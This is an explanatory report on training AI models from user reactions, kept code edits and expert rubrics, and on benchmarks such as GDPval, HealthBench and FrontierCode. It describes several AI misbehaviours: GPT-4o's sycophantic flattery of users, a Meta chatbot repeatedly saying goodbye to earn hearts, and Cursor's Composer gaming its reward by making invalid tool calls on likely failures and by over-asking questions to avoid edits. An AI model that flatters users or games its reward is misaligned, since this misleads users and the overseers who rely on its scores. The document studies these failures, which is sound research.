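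The study found a similar pattern with feedback from real conversations, where comments raised the large model's success rate from 70% to 89%. Those figures are less reliable, because a second model judged whether each problem had been fixed, and its judgments matched a human's only slightly better than chance (0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement, compared with 0.81 for the planted errors). The study tested how well models revise an answer when given feedback, but it did not train any models, so it doesn't show whether they would do better on the next person's request.

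Even accurate feedback from one user may not apply to others. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. By their count, only 48% of the feedback in real conversations would apply to everyone who made the same request. When Kleine Buening and colleagues' method trains one model for all users, it does not separate personal preferences from feedback that applies to everyone, so one person's wish for a formal email trains the model to write slightly more formally for everybody.

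### OpenAI's flattering update

The best-known failure of learning from users involved ratings. In April 2025 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. It published two accounts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and, on 2 May, the longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI trained GPT-4o by reinforcement learning with several rewards, including ones for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users liked the answers. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also added newer data and changed how the model used its memory of earlier chats. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

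The new version did well in automated tests. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and usage with those of other users. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it.

Before each release, experienced staff also spend time talking to the model. OpenAI calls these sessions "vibe checks" and says they involve "an element of judgment and taste". Some of the testers said the new version felt slightly off, though they did not single out flattery and some were more concerned about its tone and style. None of the tests that OpenAI used to decide on releases measured flattery. The company gave its users' approval more weight than its testers' unease.

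OpenAI finished releasing the new version on Friday 25 April. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this sycophancy, a tendency to please or agree with users at the expense of truth or good advice. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

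OpenAI then promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to give hands-on testing more weight. It said it would block a release over problems with a model's behaviour even if the A/B tests looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some versions early, and to value users' long-term satisfaction over their immediate reactions.

OpenAI changed several things at once, so its accounts cannot show how much of the flattery came from the ratings. They do clearly show people with trained judgement noticing a problem that user ratings had missed. But the testers had only a vague sense of the problem, and OpenAI does not say how often similar unease had proved unfounded.

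### When the score rises and quality falls

The GPT-4o update looks like a case of over-optimisation. A thumbs-up often indicates a good answer, but people also give one when an answer agrees with them or charms them. Training a model to earn ratings can therefore make it more agreeable or charming without making its answers better.

OpenAI released no figures, but Han and colleagues at Meta did for a similar experiment. They measured how often users gave a chatbot's messages a heart, partly because people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to still be using the chatbot a week later. They then trained a reward model to predict which messages would receive a heart. Across ten versions of Meta's chatbot that had not been trained to earn hearts, the model's predictions correlated at 0.95 with the rate of hearts in live tests.

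The researchers then trained three versions of a Llama model with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety but different weights on the reward for hearts. Compared with no reward for hearts, a moderate weight increased hearts by 9.7% and lowered the helpfulness score by 4%. The heaviest weight increased hearts by 28%, from about 100 to 128 per 100,000 messages, and lowered the helpfulness score by 16%.

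The main change was a more cheerful tone, but the model also said goodbye more often. Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. The share of responses containing the word rose from 0.7% to 2.8% in the most heavily trained version, which sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to people who had not finished talking. Hearts were not a safe training target, even though the reward model had predicted them well for ordinary chatbots.

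To fix this, Han and colleagues tried several weights and kept the moderate one. They also suggest rewarding hearts only when an answer already has a high helpfulness score, which should let the chatbot say goodbye when the user really is leaving.

### Preventing flattery

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* when training on preferences makes a model more likely to agree with a user's mistake. They divide possible answers into those that agree with the user and those that correct the user. In the ideal solution described earlier, training multiplies each answer's probability by a factor proportional to exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the drift penalty. Agreement therefore becomes more common exactly when the average of exp(r/β) is higher among agreeing answers than among corrections.

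A reward can therefore discourage flattery under light training but encourage it under heavy training. Suppose a model agrees with a mistaken user half the time. Every correction earns a reward of 1. Nine in ten agreeing answers earn 0, but one in ten is so charming that it earns 3. Agreeing answers average only 0.3, so light training, with β at 10, reduces agreement slightly, to 48%. With β at 1, agreement rises to 52%. With β at 0.5, it reaches 85%, because most of the model's answers are now the charming ones. A developer who had tried only light training would have thought the reward was safe.

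Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour flattery, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for 30–40% of the questions. When the researchers had a model write several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, flattery increased on those questions and decreased on the others.

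They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of any answer that endorses a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is β times the logarithm of the ratio between the two averages. In the example with β at 0.5, this penalty is about 0.86 and brings agreement back to 50%. They prove that it changes the trained model as little as possible, but did not test it in training. Earlier experiments by Papadatos and Freedman had found that a similar penalty reduces flattery. The developer needs an automatic way to detect agreement with a false belief, which is difficult because users often only hint at what they believe. Heavy training can also exploit the detector's mistakes.

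Ratings are not the only source of the problem. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models, from those with no post-training to finished releases, on multiple-choice questions. Even the models without post-training shifted towards a wrong answer when the question included someone's suggestion of it, and they shifted further if the suggestion came from a professor than from an unreliable source. But those models largely kept their answers when a user objected without giving a reason, while every post-trained version gave way more often. If the user named an alternative, most post-trained versions abandoned confident answers nearly as often as uncertain ones.

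Kleine Buening and colleagues' method uses the model's reaction to a user's reply as its training target, so if a user objects to a correct answer and the model gives way, training will reinforce the error. Scores on knowledge questions hardly changed in their experiments, so mistaken objections were probably rare or offset by sound ones. They acknowledge that the method cannot tell well-meant feedback from a deliberate attempt to steer the model, which would matter more if a developer kept training on live conversations.

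### Whose judgement is in the logs?

People often ask a chatbot for help because they lack the expertise to do the work themselves. Someone without legal training who asks for a tenancy agreement can tell whether it is readable and mentions the deposit, but usually not whether a senior lawyer would have worded the deposit clause differently. If they thank the chatbot, a developer reading the log cannot tell from the thanks whether the clause was any good.

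Shapira and colleagues suspect that flattery is worst when people judge the answers to their own questions, because someone with a mistaken belief will tend to prefer answers that fit it. They have not tested this, but almost every rating in a chat log comes from the person who asked the question. A developer can avoid this by having someone else judge the answers, though for professional work that person would need to be an expert.

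Han and colleagues, by contrast, argue that a chatbot should serve the people who use it, whereas hired annotators follow guidelines written by researchers. This is reasonable for the tone of a casual chat, since users know best what they enjoy. It is less convincing for accuracy, because their reward model, trained on users' heart reactions, was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones.

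Users know some things that a hired expert doesn't, such as what they wanted and, sometimes, what happened when they tried the answer. A person who pastes an error message back into the chat has tested the code, and needs no expertise to report that it failed. A model can learn from such replies to make fewer plain mistakes and follow instructions more closely, so that people need to correct its drafts less often. It can learn much less from them about which of two working programs an experienced engineer would prefer.

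Some users are experts, and their replies could teach a model more. But a log does not normally show which users are experts, so a developer who pools all the replies will have the same problem as in the earlier example, where ninety lay judges outvoted ten experts.

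## Programming: a coding assistant trained on the edits users keep

A chat log rarely shows what the user did with an answer, but a code editor can record this because programmers accept, change and delete the model's code in the same program that suggested it. The assistant's developers can therefore capture some judgements that people never put into words. For example, a programmer who finds a line clumsy but can't explain why can still delete it, which gives the developers implicit feedback.

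The makers of Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, trained two models on this kind of feedback. Tab suggests code as the programmer types. Composer is an agent, a model that carries out a whole request by reading files, editing them and running commands.

### Tab: when to suggest nothing

Whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, Tab predicts the next edit. If it is confident enough, it shows a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the model handled over 400 million requests a day, so Cursor had a large record of accepted and rejected suggestions.

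Unwanted suggestions break a programmer's concentration, and sometimes no model could know what the programmer will do next. Tab therefore had to learn when to show nothing. Jackson and colleagues illustrate this with a model that should make a suggestion only if the programmer is at least 25% likely to accept it. An accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one earns -0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance of acceptance, the average reward for making a suggestion is

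0.75p - 0.25(1 - p) = p - 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so the model learns to show nothing when p is lower. Cursor's actual reward was more complicated and also accounted for the suggestion's size.

Each update has to be trained on suggestions from the current version of the model, because an older version would have made different ones. Cursor therefore released a version, waited for programmers to use it, and trained on the results before releasing the next. The cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours, whereas most developers release a new model every few months.

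The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed. If the old model had made 100 suggestions and programmers had accepted 30, the new one would make 79, and they would still accept about 30 but dismiss 49 instead of 70. Tab had apparently learned to interrupt less, but the figures do not show that the code it suggested was any better.

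GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that the company optimised the original Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. A model that offered only closing brackets would have a high acceptance rate but save programmers almost no work. GitHub began to count the characters that programmers accepted and then kept, and a later model raised that figure by 20%.

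### Composer: a new version every five hours

Cursor first trained Composer with reinforcement learning in simulated coding environments. AI Engineer's *Building Cursor Composer*, based on a talk by Cursor's Lee Robinson, explains that the model attempted the same request several times from the same starting point so that Cursor's system could compare the attempts. Early versions made too many edits. With more training, Composer more often searched the project and read the relevant files before changing anything.

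A simulation can reproduce a programmer's computer quite faithfully, but simulating the programmer is much harder. In March 2026 Cursor described a way to train on real users instead. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor begins each cycle by collecting billions of tokens from people's use of the current version. Its software turns the users' responses into rewards, which the training program uses to adjust the model. Cursor then tests the new version, including on its own benchmark, CursorBench, and releases it if nothing important has got worse. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day.

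Cursor hurries for the same reason as with Tab. Training on an older version's behaviour would be harder and increase the risk of over-optimisation. Even fresh data is noisy, and Cursor needs a lot of it to make progress.

Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test. Edits that persisted in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before users got a response fell by 10.3%. Cursor does not give the underlying rates or margins of error. The improvements in users' reactions are small, and the faster responses may account for part of them. Still, the test measured the reactions of programmers doing their own work, whereas AI judges scored most of the experiments on chatbots.

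### How Composer gamed its reward

In live training, gaps between the reward and what its designers intended can appear at any stage, from collecting data to calculating the reward. Jackson and colleagues describe two gaps that Composer exploited.

Composer acts through tool calls, which are formatted instructions to, for example, read a file or run a command. Cursor's system originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call. Failed attempts received a negative reward and became less probable, while invalid calls received no reward and so became relatively more common. Composer learned to avoid the penalty by making an invalid call on tasks it was likely to fail.

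If success scores 1 and failure scores -1, a genuine attempt at a task with a 30% chance of success scores -0.4 on average, which is worse than the 0 from an example that isn't counted. Tab's designers had deliberately given it a way to score 0 in doubtful cases. Composer's designers had done so by accident, by leaving broken calls out of the data. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping those calls and counting them as failures.

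The second, subtler gap arose because part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, so it could not lose points for code it had not written. It began asking the user clarifying questions when an edit was risky. Cursor wanted Composer to ask questions when a request was ambiguous, as a good programmer does. But the reward kept favouring questions however many Composer asked, and the share of responses containing an edit fell steeply. Cursor's staff noticed this while monitoring the model and changed the reward to stop the decline, though they do not say exactly how.

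Composer went from editing too much to editing too little. Part of experienced programmers' professional taste is a sense of when a request is clear enough to act on. A reward based on whether users keep each edit contains little information about that sense.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes such tricks harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but real users notice when their work is not getting done, which alerts developers to the problem. This works only if users' dissatisfaction reaches the training system. Cursor had been discarding the examples with broken calls, and it noticed the excess of questions by tracking how often Composer made edits. In the second case at least, the company still needed people who knew roughly how a good assistant should behave.

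### What does a kept edit prove?

Programmers may keep code because it is good, because they haven't read it closely, because it will do for a prototype, or because changing it is more work than putting up with it. A kept edit shows only that the programmer noticed no fault that seemed worth fixing. Deletions can mislead too, since a programmer may remove good code after deciding to drop a feature.

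Cursor also collects its feedback early, usually within an hour of Composer suggesting an edit, but some faults take far longer to cause trouble. Suppose Composer writes a function for formatting dates in a project that already has one. The new function works, so the programmer keeps it. A year later, a colleague fixes a bug in one function and overlooks the other. By then Composer could have gone through more than 1,700 versions, and nobody is likely to trace the trouble back to the original edit.

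Kept edits may become somewhat better evidence as agents make code easier to change. Someone who can ask for a rewrite in one sentence has less reason to keep a clumsy function, provided they read the code. Cursor also expects agents to work on longer tasks and users to check on them less often. It would then get less feedback, but the feedback would be clearer because users would be judging finished work.

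Programmers in different organisations also follow different conventions. If one firm requires a convention and another forbids it, their edits on that point will tend to cancel out when Cursor pools everyone's edits. Cursor is exploring versions of Composer tailored to particular organisations, which could learn more of each firm's taste.

### Review, faults and maintenance

Code review provides a later and usually stricter judgement. In open-source projects, an outside contributor can propose a change by submitting a pull request, and a maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, decides whether to merge it. Because the maintainer may have to look after that code for years, the decision to merge it is better evidence of quality than the contributor's decision to keep it.

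However, reviewers have become less demanding. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) followed 669 developers in 103 projects before and after they adopted AI agents. Their reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive. The same thing happened among 228 developers in projects without agents, so adopting an agent does not seem to be the cause. The developers who adopted agents also tested their code slightly more than before, so they had not become careless in general. But a model trained on merge decisions would learn from reviews that are becoming more permissive.

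Rejections are also hard to interpret because they often don't identify what is wrong with the code. Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, examined pull requests that maintainers had flagged as "AI slop", meaning low-quality generated work. The number of these requests grew in mid-2025 and peaked in May 2026. Maintainers merged few of them and typically closed them within three days, mostly without giving a reason. Some of those who gave one said only that the code looked AI-generated. A model trained on these rejections might learn to hide that its code is AI-generated without learning to write better code.

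The large number of pull requests also affects how much judgement a project needs. Better first attempts reduce the need for correction only if growth in the volume of work doesn't outweigh the improvement. If agents halved the share of pull requests that deserved rejection but tripled the number submitted, maintainers would have 50% more to reject.

Faults that appear after a merge are evidence that the contributor and reviewer did not have when they judged the change. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Barnett, 2026) followed 6,774 merged pull requests from five coding agents, including Cursor's, and 5,044 by humans in the same projects over the same period. The odds of needing a later fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents' changes. If 10% of the human changes had needed a fix, for example, about 15% of the agents' changes would have. The agents may have worked on different kinds of task, so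 the difference may not reflect skill alone. The agent that wrote the original change also wrote about 70% of the fixes, so the extra faults did not create a proportional amount of programming for people, although someone may still have had to notice the fault and check the repair.

Ease of maintenance is harder to measure. Code can run for years without a fault and still slow down the people who change it. To train on this, an AI developer would have to record how long later changes took and work out how much of the delay the original code caused. That evidence would arrive far too late for a five-hour cycle. The developer could train a reward model to predict later faults or delays from the code itself, but Composer might then learn to exploit that model's mistakes.

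### Would maintainers accept code that passes its tests?

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has twice compared automated test results with people's judgement of the same code. In its *Research Update* (2025), an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, whose own programmers had taken 1.3 hours per task on average. The agent's code passed the tests in 38% of attempts, but METR's staff examined 15 of its submissions and judged none ready to merge.

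Four of those 15 had passed every test. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had problems such as bad formatting, and two had other weaknesses, such as code that was hard to read or maintain. METR estimated that each would take a person about 26 minutes to fix. A programmer in a hurry might well keep such code, and a system like Cursor's would then count it as a success.

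That study was small, and METR's own staff did the judging. For a larger one, METR (2026) recruited four active maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three widely used Python projects. They reviewed 296 pull requests from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The pull requests were attempts at tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems in open-source projects, graded by automated tests. All but 31 had passed those tests.

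The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. METR mixed in 47 human changes that the projects had already merged. It asked the maintainers to review everything as they normally would, except to overlook missing tests, which made the standard easier for the models to meet.

The maintainers accepted 68% of the human changes. Of the AI changes that passed the automated tests, they accepted roughly a third to a half, depending on the model. METR divided the models' results by 68% to allow for the maintainers' strictness and inconsistency. After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. The models' success rate was on average 24 percentage points lower when judged by the maintainers than when judged by the tests.

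Some of these rejections had little to do with taste, because the changes did not solve the problem or broke other parts of the project. Better tests might have caught these failures. The maintainers rejected other changes for poor quality, such as verbose code or code that ignored the project's conventions. Many of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's attempts failed the tests, while more of Claude Opus 4's passed and fell short only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on quality. GPT-5 was considerably weaker on quality than the Claude models.

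The maintainers reviewed human-written changes that their own projects had once accepted. They rated these changes as about 90% of the way to being mergeable on average, but turned down about a third of them. Some of the rejections may be due to the artificial setting, since the problems were old and the maintainers could not run their usual checks. METR also attributes some to personal judgement about the finishing touches. A model trained on one maintainer's verdicts would therefore learn some preferences that other maintainers do not share.

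METR stresses that the agents had only one attempt, whereas human contributors normally revise their work after a review. A single attempt is the right test of an agent's first draft, but it overstates the work left for people, because an agent may be able to fix a problem after one comment.

Developers have also found it easier to train models to pass tests than to meet standards that no program can check. In November 2026, METR found that models were still weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

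### Grading newer models by maintainers' standards

Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, has tried to put maintainers' standards into a form that a computer can apply. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how more than 20 maintainers wrote tasks based on their own projects, each with a rubric, which is a list of criteria with points attached. A maintainer spent over 40 hours on each task. Some criteria are blockers, which a solution must meet to score any points, while others, such as readability, only add points.

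Programs check some of the criteria. For example, the grading system checks whether an agent's tests are useful by running them on the original faulty code, where they should fail. A language model judges less tangible qualities. The maintainers also wrote lazy solutions to see whether the rubric would accept them, and unusual but valid ones to see whether it would reject them.

In one task, Claude Opus 4.8 had to create a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a project. For warnings several lines long, it used the function for the first line but printed the rest directly to the screen. The output was correct, so ordinary tests could miss the problem. But if someone later changed the function to write to a file, only the first line of each of these warnings would go to the file, and the rest would still appear on the screen. Under the rubric, this is a reason to reject the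 change.

When FrontierCode appeared in June 2026, Opus 4.8 had the best score on the 50 hardest tasks, 13.4%. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes the harder version that replaced it in October, which has larger tasks and puts more weight on thoroughness. For instance, if a request mentions a bug in one part of the code, the agent should notice that a similar part has the same bug. On this version, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5%, GPT-6 Astra 42.8% and Grok 4.7 28.6%. Cognition reports that models still struggle to work out what users intend, respect unstated constraints, and foresee the long-term effects of a change.

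A solution that misses any blocker scores 0, and one that meets them all can still lose points for style, so these scores are not the share of solutions that a maintainer would merge. Under this scoring, Opus 5.5 must have met every blocker in at least 45.5% of its attempts. The standard is also stricter than the one real projects apply, since in 80% of tasks Cognition's reference solution differs from the change that the project merged. METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human-written changes they reviewed, so human programmers might also fall well short of 100%.

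*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) reports higher scores on a different set of 100 tasks, written by practising engineers and drawn from 87 open-source projects. This benchmark also has criteria for what a maintainer would refuse to merge, but it gives partial credit. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%. Pigott chose tasks that were difficult for current models, so the scores probably understate how well these models handle routine work. The tasks are also far larger than those in METR's second study. The median model solution changes 471 lines of code, while the human solutions METR used changed about 17 lines on average.

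The models were also inconsistent. Each attempted every task five times, and on 80 of the 100 tasks no model earned full marks on all five attempts. A firm that generates several versions therefore still needs a programmer, or an automated grader built on programmers' judgements, to choose reliably which one to keep.

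## Office and medical work: models graded by professionals

Programmers can run code to see whether it works, and code editors record which lines they keep. Most other professional work leaves no such evidence. No program can test whether a consultant's report gives the right advice, and AI developers rarely see what the client did with it, so they pay professionals to judge such work and use those judgments to train and test models.

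### Buying professionals' judgement

A developer who wants a model to draft better contracts can pay lawyers to write example contracts for imitation learning, to label which of two contracts they prefer, or to write rubrics like those that maintainers wrote for Cognition's coding tests. Writing a rubric takes longer than giving a preference label, but the developer can use the rubric to grade every later attempt at the same task.

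Many developers hire through companies such as Scale AI and Mercor, which recruit the professionals and manage their work. Mercor said in October 2025 that it was paying its experts more than $85 an hour on average, and more than $1.5 million a day in total. At that rate, its experts would be working about 17,600 hours a day, equal to about 2,200 people working eight-hour days.

Companies publish more about the experts who build their tests than about those who supply training data. For GDPval, its test of computer-based work in many occupations, OpenAI required experts to have at least four years' experience and go through an interview, a background check and a quiz. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) report in *GDPval* that fewer than one in ten applicants got to write tasks. The experts had 14 years' experience on average, and their past employers included Goldman Sachs, BBC News and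 Massachusetts General Hospital. OpenAI describes them as well paid but gives no figures.

Work that already exists can be much cheaper. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built a test from freelance projects, most of them completed for earlier clients. They paid an average of $41 per sample, although the projects they kept had cost an average of $633 to produce. The price was probably low because the freelancers had usually been paid already and had little to do beyond handing over the files.

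Other buyers want rarer specialists. In November 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis released GDPx, a test covering fields such as chip design, biology and quantitative trading. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that they needed 14 specialised data suppliers to produce the test's 206 tasks.

### How a rubric becomes a reward

To train on a rubric, a developer has to turn it into a single score. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) uses a weighted sum of the criteria, which in its simplest form is

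reward = (w1c1 + w2c2 + ... + wkck) / (w1 + w2 + ... + wk)

Here w is the number of points for a criterion, and c is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it does not. A language model usually decides which. If the rubric has only one criterion, which a program can check, such as whether the answer to a sum is right, the formula reduces to the ordinary pass-or-fail reward.

One GDPval task asks for a price quote from a medical equipment manufacturer, using the company's price list and following World Health Organization (WHO) standards. Suppose an experienced account manager wrote this rubric for it, and a model produced two quotes:

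| Criterion | Points | Quote A | Quote B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every price matches the price list | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Every item meets the WHO standard | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| The total is correct | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| The quote gives delivery terms | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| The layout is easy to follow | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Reward | | 15/20 = 0.75 | 14/20 = 0.70 |

The average here is 0.725, and reinforcement learning that favours above-average attempts would make quotes like A more likely. But the customer cannot buy the equipment in quote A, because it fails the WHO standard, whereas someone could tidy up quote B and add the delivery terms in a few minutes. The account manager knew that the standard mattered more, but still wrote a rubric that scored quote A higher. Making the standard a blocker, as Cognition does for the worst faults in code, would correct the ranking.

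Partial credit helps when every attempt at a hard task fails. A pass-or-fail reward then gives the model nothing to learn from, while a rubric can still separate the better failures from the worse ones. Researchers call this more detailed kind of reward dense. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) proposes rubrics shaped by experts for work that no program can check.

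Rubrics can also help when a program can check the answer, because a pass-or-fail reward would give full marks to a model that reached the right result by faulty reasoning. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of research on rubrics, cites work that deducted points for such reasoning in mathematics, and an experiment in which combining checkable and rubric rewards worked better than using either alone.

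### GDPval: comparing documents blind

OpenAI began with the nine sectors that each account for more than 5% of America's GDP. From each sector, it chose the mainly computer-based occupations with the highest total earnings. This gave it 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, industrial engineers and estate agents. Professionals then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the document or other product that the professional made in response. On average, five reviewers examined each task, and one of them had to confirm that someone else in the occupation could complete it with the material provided.

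The main comparisons used 220 of these tasks, which had taken professionals nearly seven hours each on average. Other professionals in the same occupation received the request, the files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, which they ranked. Each comparison usually took more than an hour. OpenAI removed the models' names from the filenames, but graders could sometimes guess the source of the work because OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

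Graders often disagreed. OpenAI scored each verdict as 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if they preferred the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. It measured agreement as 1 minus the difference between two graders' scores, so a win and a tie counted as half an agreement. By this measure the graders agreed 71% of the time, which is about two-fifths of the way from the 50% that coin tosses would produce to full agreement. One professional's choice between two documents is therefore a poor guide to another's, though averages over hundreds of comparisons can still be fairly precise.

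Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest in the first GDPval results, published in autumn 2025. Graders rated 47.6% of its work as good as or better than the professional's. It did especially well on the look of documents and slides, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%, with 60% wins and 14% ties (Brand and Burnham, 2026, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*). EconoTimes reported in October 2026 that OpenAI gave no GDPval result for its later model GPT-6 Astra.

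Brand and Burnham, who work with the research group Epoch AI, point out that little is known about how the graders reached their verdicts. Graders might have imagined paying for the work or been swayed by a neat layout. If layout often swayed them, the 74% figure overstates how good the work was.

### What a win rate leaves to check

A model's win rate doesn't measure how much of its work an employer could send to clients unread. At a rate near 50%, the model appears to do as well as a professional, but each piece is compared with only one person's attempt. A winning piece may have beaten weak work, and a losing one may still be usable.

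OpenAI asked another group of professionals to review the tasks GPT-5 had lost. About 3% of their ratings were "catastrophic", meaning the work would have been harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a mistaken diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. Another 26% or so were "bad", or unfit for use. In 23% of cases the new grader disagreed with the first and preferred GPT-5's version. In the rest, nearly half, GPT-5's work was acceptable but not as good as the human's.

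GPT-5 lost about six comparisons in ten, for a win rate of only 39%. But if those ratings are typical, well over half of its work was usable. About 18% was unfit for use, including nearly 2% that was dangerous. A firm that sent out everything unread would send something dangerous about once in every 50 or 60 tasks, and it could identify the dangerous work only by having someone competent read everything.

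That reading takes time. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated how long a professional would need if they asked the model for a draft, checked it, and did the whole task by hand if the draft was not good enough:

time = model's time + checking time + (1 - w) × time by hand

Here w is the model's win rate. Doing a task by hand took 404 minutes on average, and checking a draft took 109. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes, making it 90 times faster than the professional. With w at 0.39, the total is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, a saving of 11%. GPT-4o was even faster but won so rarely that using it would have made the professional slower. Someone who kept asking GPT-5 for new versions until one was good enough would need about 291 minutes, nearly all of it spent judging drafts.

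With GPT-5.2 Pro's 74% in the same formula and the other figures unchanged, the total falls to about 219 minutes, half of it spent checking. Even if a model always matched the professional, checking would still take 109 minutes. As drafts improve, employers will therefore still need someone who can tell whether the work is good long after they stop needing anyone to redo it. That changes only when an employer trusts the model enough to skip or shorten the check.

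These are rough estimates. People check faster with practice, and they can often repair a draft without starting again. The formula also leaves out the checking that employers do on human work. On the other hand, it omits the harm from a catastrophic mistake that the checker misses.

Some of the most common faults were easy to describe. Claude, Gemini and Grok lost mostly because they didn't follow instructions, and GPT-5 because of its formatting. OpenAI wrote a long general prompt that told GPT-5, among other things, to convert each page into an image and look at it before submitting. The share of PowerPoint files with glaring formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and the black squares that had appeared in over half of its PDFs disappeared. Together with other small changes to the prompt, this raised GPT-5's win rate by five percentage points. Without the prompt, a manager would have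 had to point out the same faults in one document after another.

GDPval is less informative about standards that are harder to express, because OpenAI left out tasks that depend heavily on tacit knowledge or on communication with other people. The requests were also unusually detailed. When the researchers cut them to 42% of their original length, removing details such as where to find a figure or how to approach the problem, GPT-5 did worse and struggled to identify the context it needed. Experienced employees often get one-line requests from their managers and have to decide what would be useful.

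### Physicians' criteria for medical answers

OpenAI's medical benchmark, HealthBench, uses rubrics to grade models. Released in May 2025, it contains 5,000 conversations between a model and either a patient or a health worker. OpenAI hired 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries, and they wrote 48,562 criteria for judging the model's next reply. GPT-4.1 decides whether the reply meets each criterion. Each one adds or subtracts up to ten points, so a reply might gain points for telling someone to call an ambulance and lose them for recommending an unsafe dose.

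Most of these criteria apply to a single conversation and reflect the view of the physician who wrote them. OpenAI also wrote 34 general criteria, on matters such as recognising an emergency, and applied each only where most of the physicians it consulted agreed that it was relevant. It found that GPT-4.1's decisions on whether replies met these general criteria matched physicians' decisions about as well as physicians' matched each other's. Physicians sometimes disagreed even though they had the criterion in writing.

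OpenAI also asked physicians to write replies. Those who worked without AI scored well below the models. Others started from replies by OpenAI's September 2024 models and improved them on average. When OpenAI repeated this with replies by its April 2025 models, the physicians' changes no longer raised the score.

If the scores are right, physicians could no longer correct these replies after about seven months, and the models have improved a great deal since. This is some of the best evidence that the need for correction can disappear. But physicians do not normally write chatbot replies, and theirs were shorter. A longer reply has more chances to meet a criterion, so a doctor might have lost points for shortening one to what a frightened patient could take in.

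The grading could also have missed real improvements. A change raises the score only if a criterion covers it and GPT-4.1 notices it. In Don-Yehiya and colleagues' experiment, an AI judge barely preferred answers in which a planted error had been corrected. HealthBench shows that physicians could no longer improve the replies by the standards other physicians had written down. A blind comparison by physicians would better test whether they could still improve the replies in ways those standards don't cover.

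### Work that meets the criteria and still fails

Mazeika and colleagues first tried writing a rubric for each project in the Remote Labor Index, but found that work could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design. They dropped the rubrics and asked human evaluators whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as what they had paid for.

The test has 240 projects, most of them from the freelance marketplace Upwork. They include animations, architectural drawings, product designs and data analysis, and took freelancers 29 hours on average. Evaluators compare the AI's files with the freelancer's and explain their verdict in writing. A project counts as automated if the AI's work satisfies the brief at least as well as the freelancer's and a client would accept it.

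The evaluators agreed more than 94% of the time, compared with 71% in GDPval. But at first they rejected nearly every project, and two judges who each approved 2.5% of projects at random would agree 95% of the time. The high agreement rate is therefore weak evidence that the evaluators had the same standard for borderline work.

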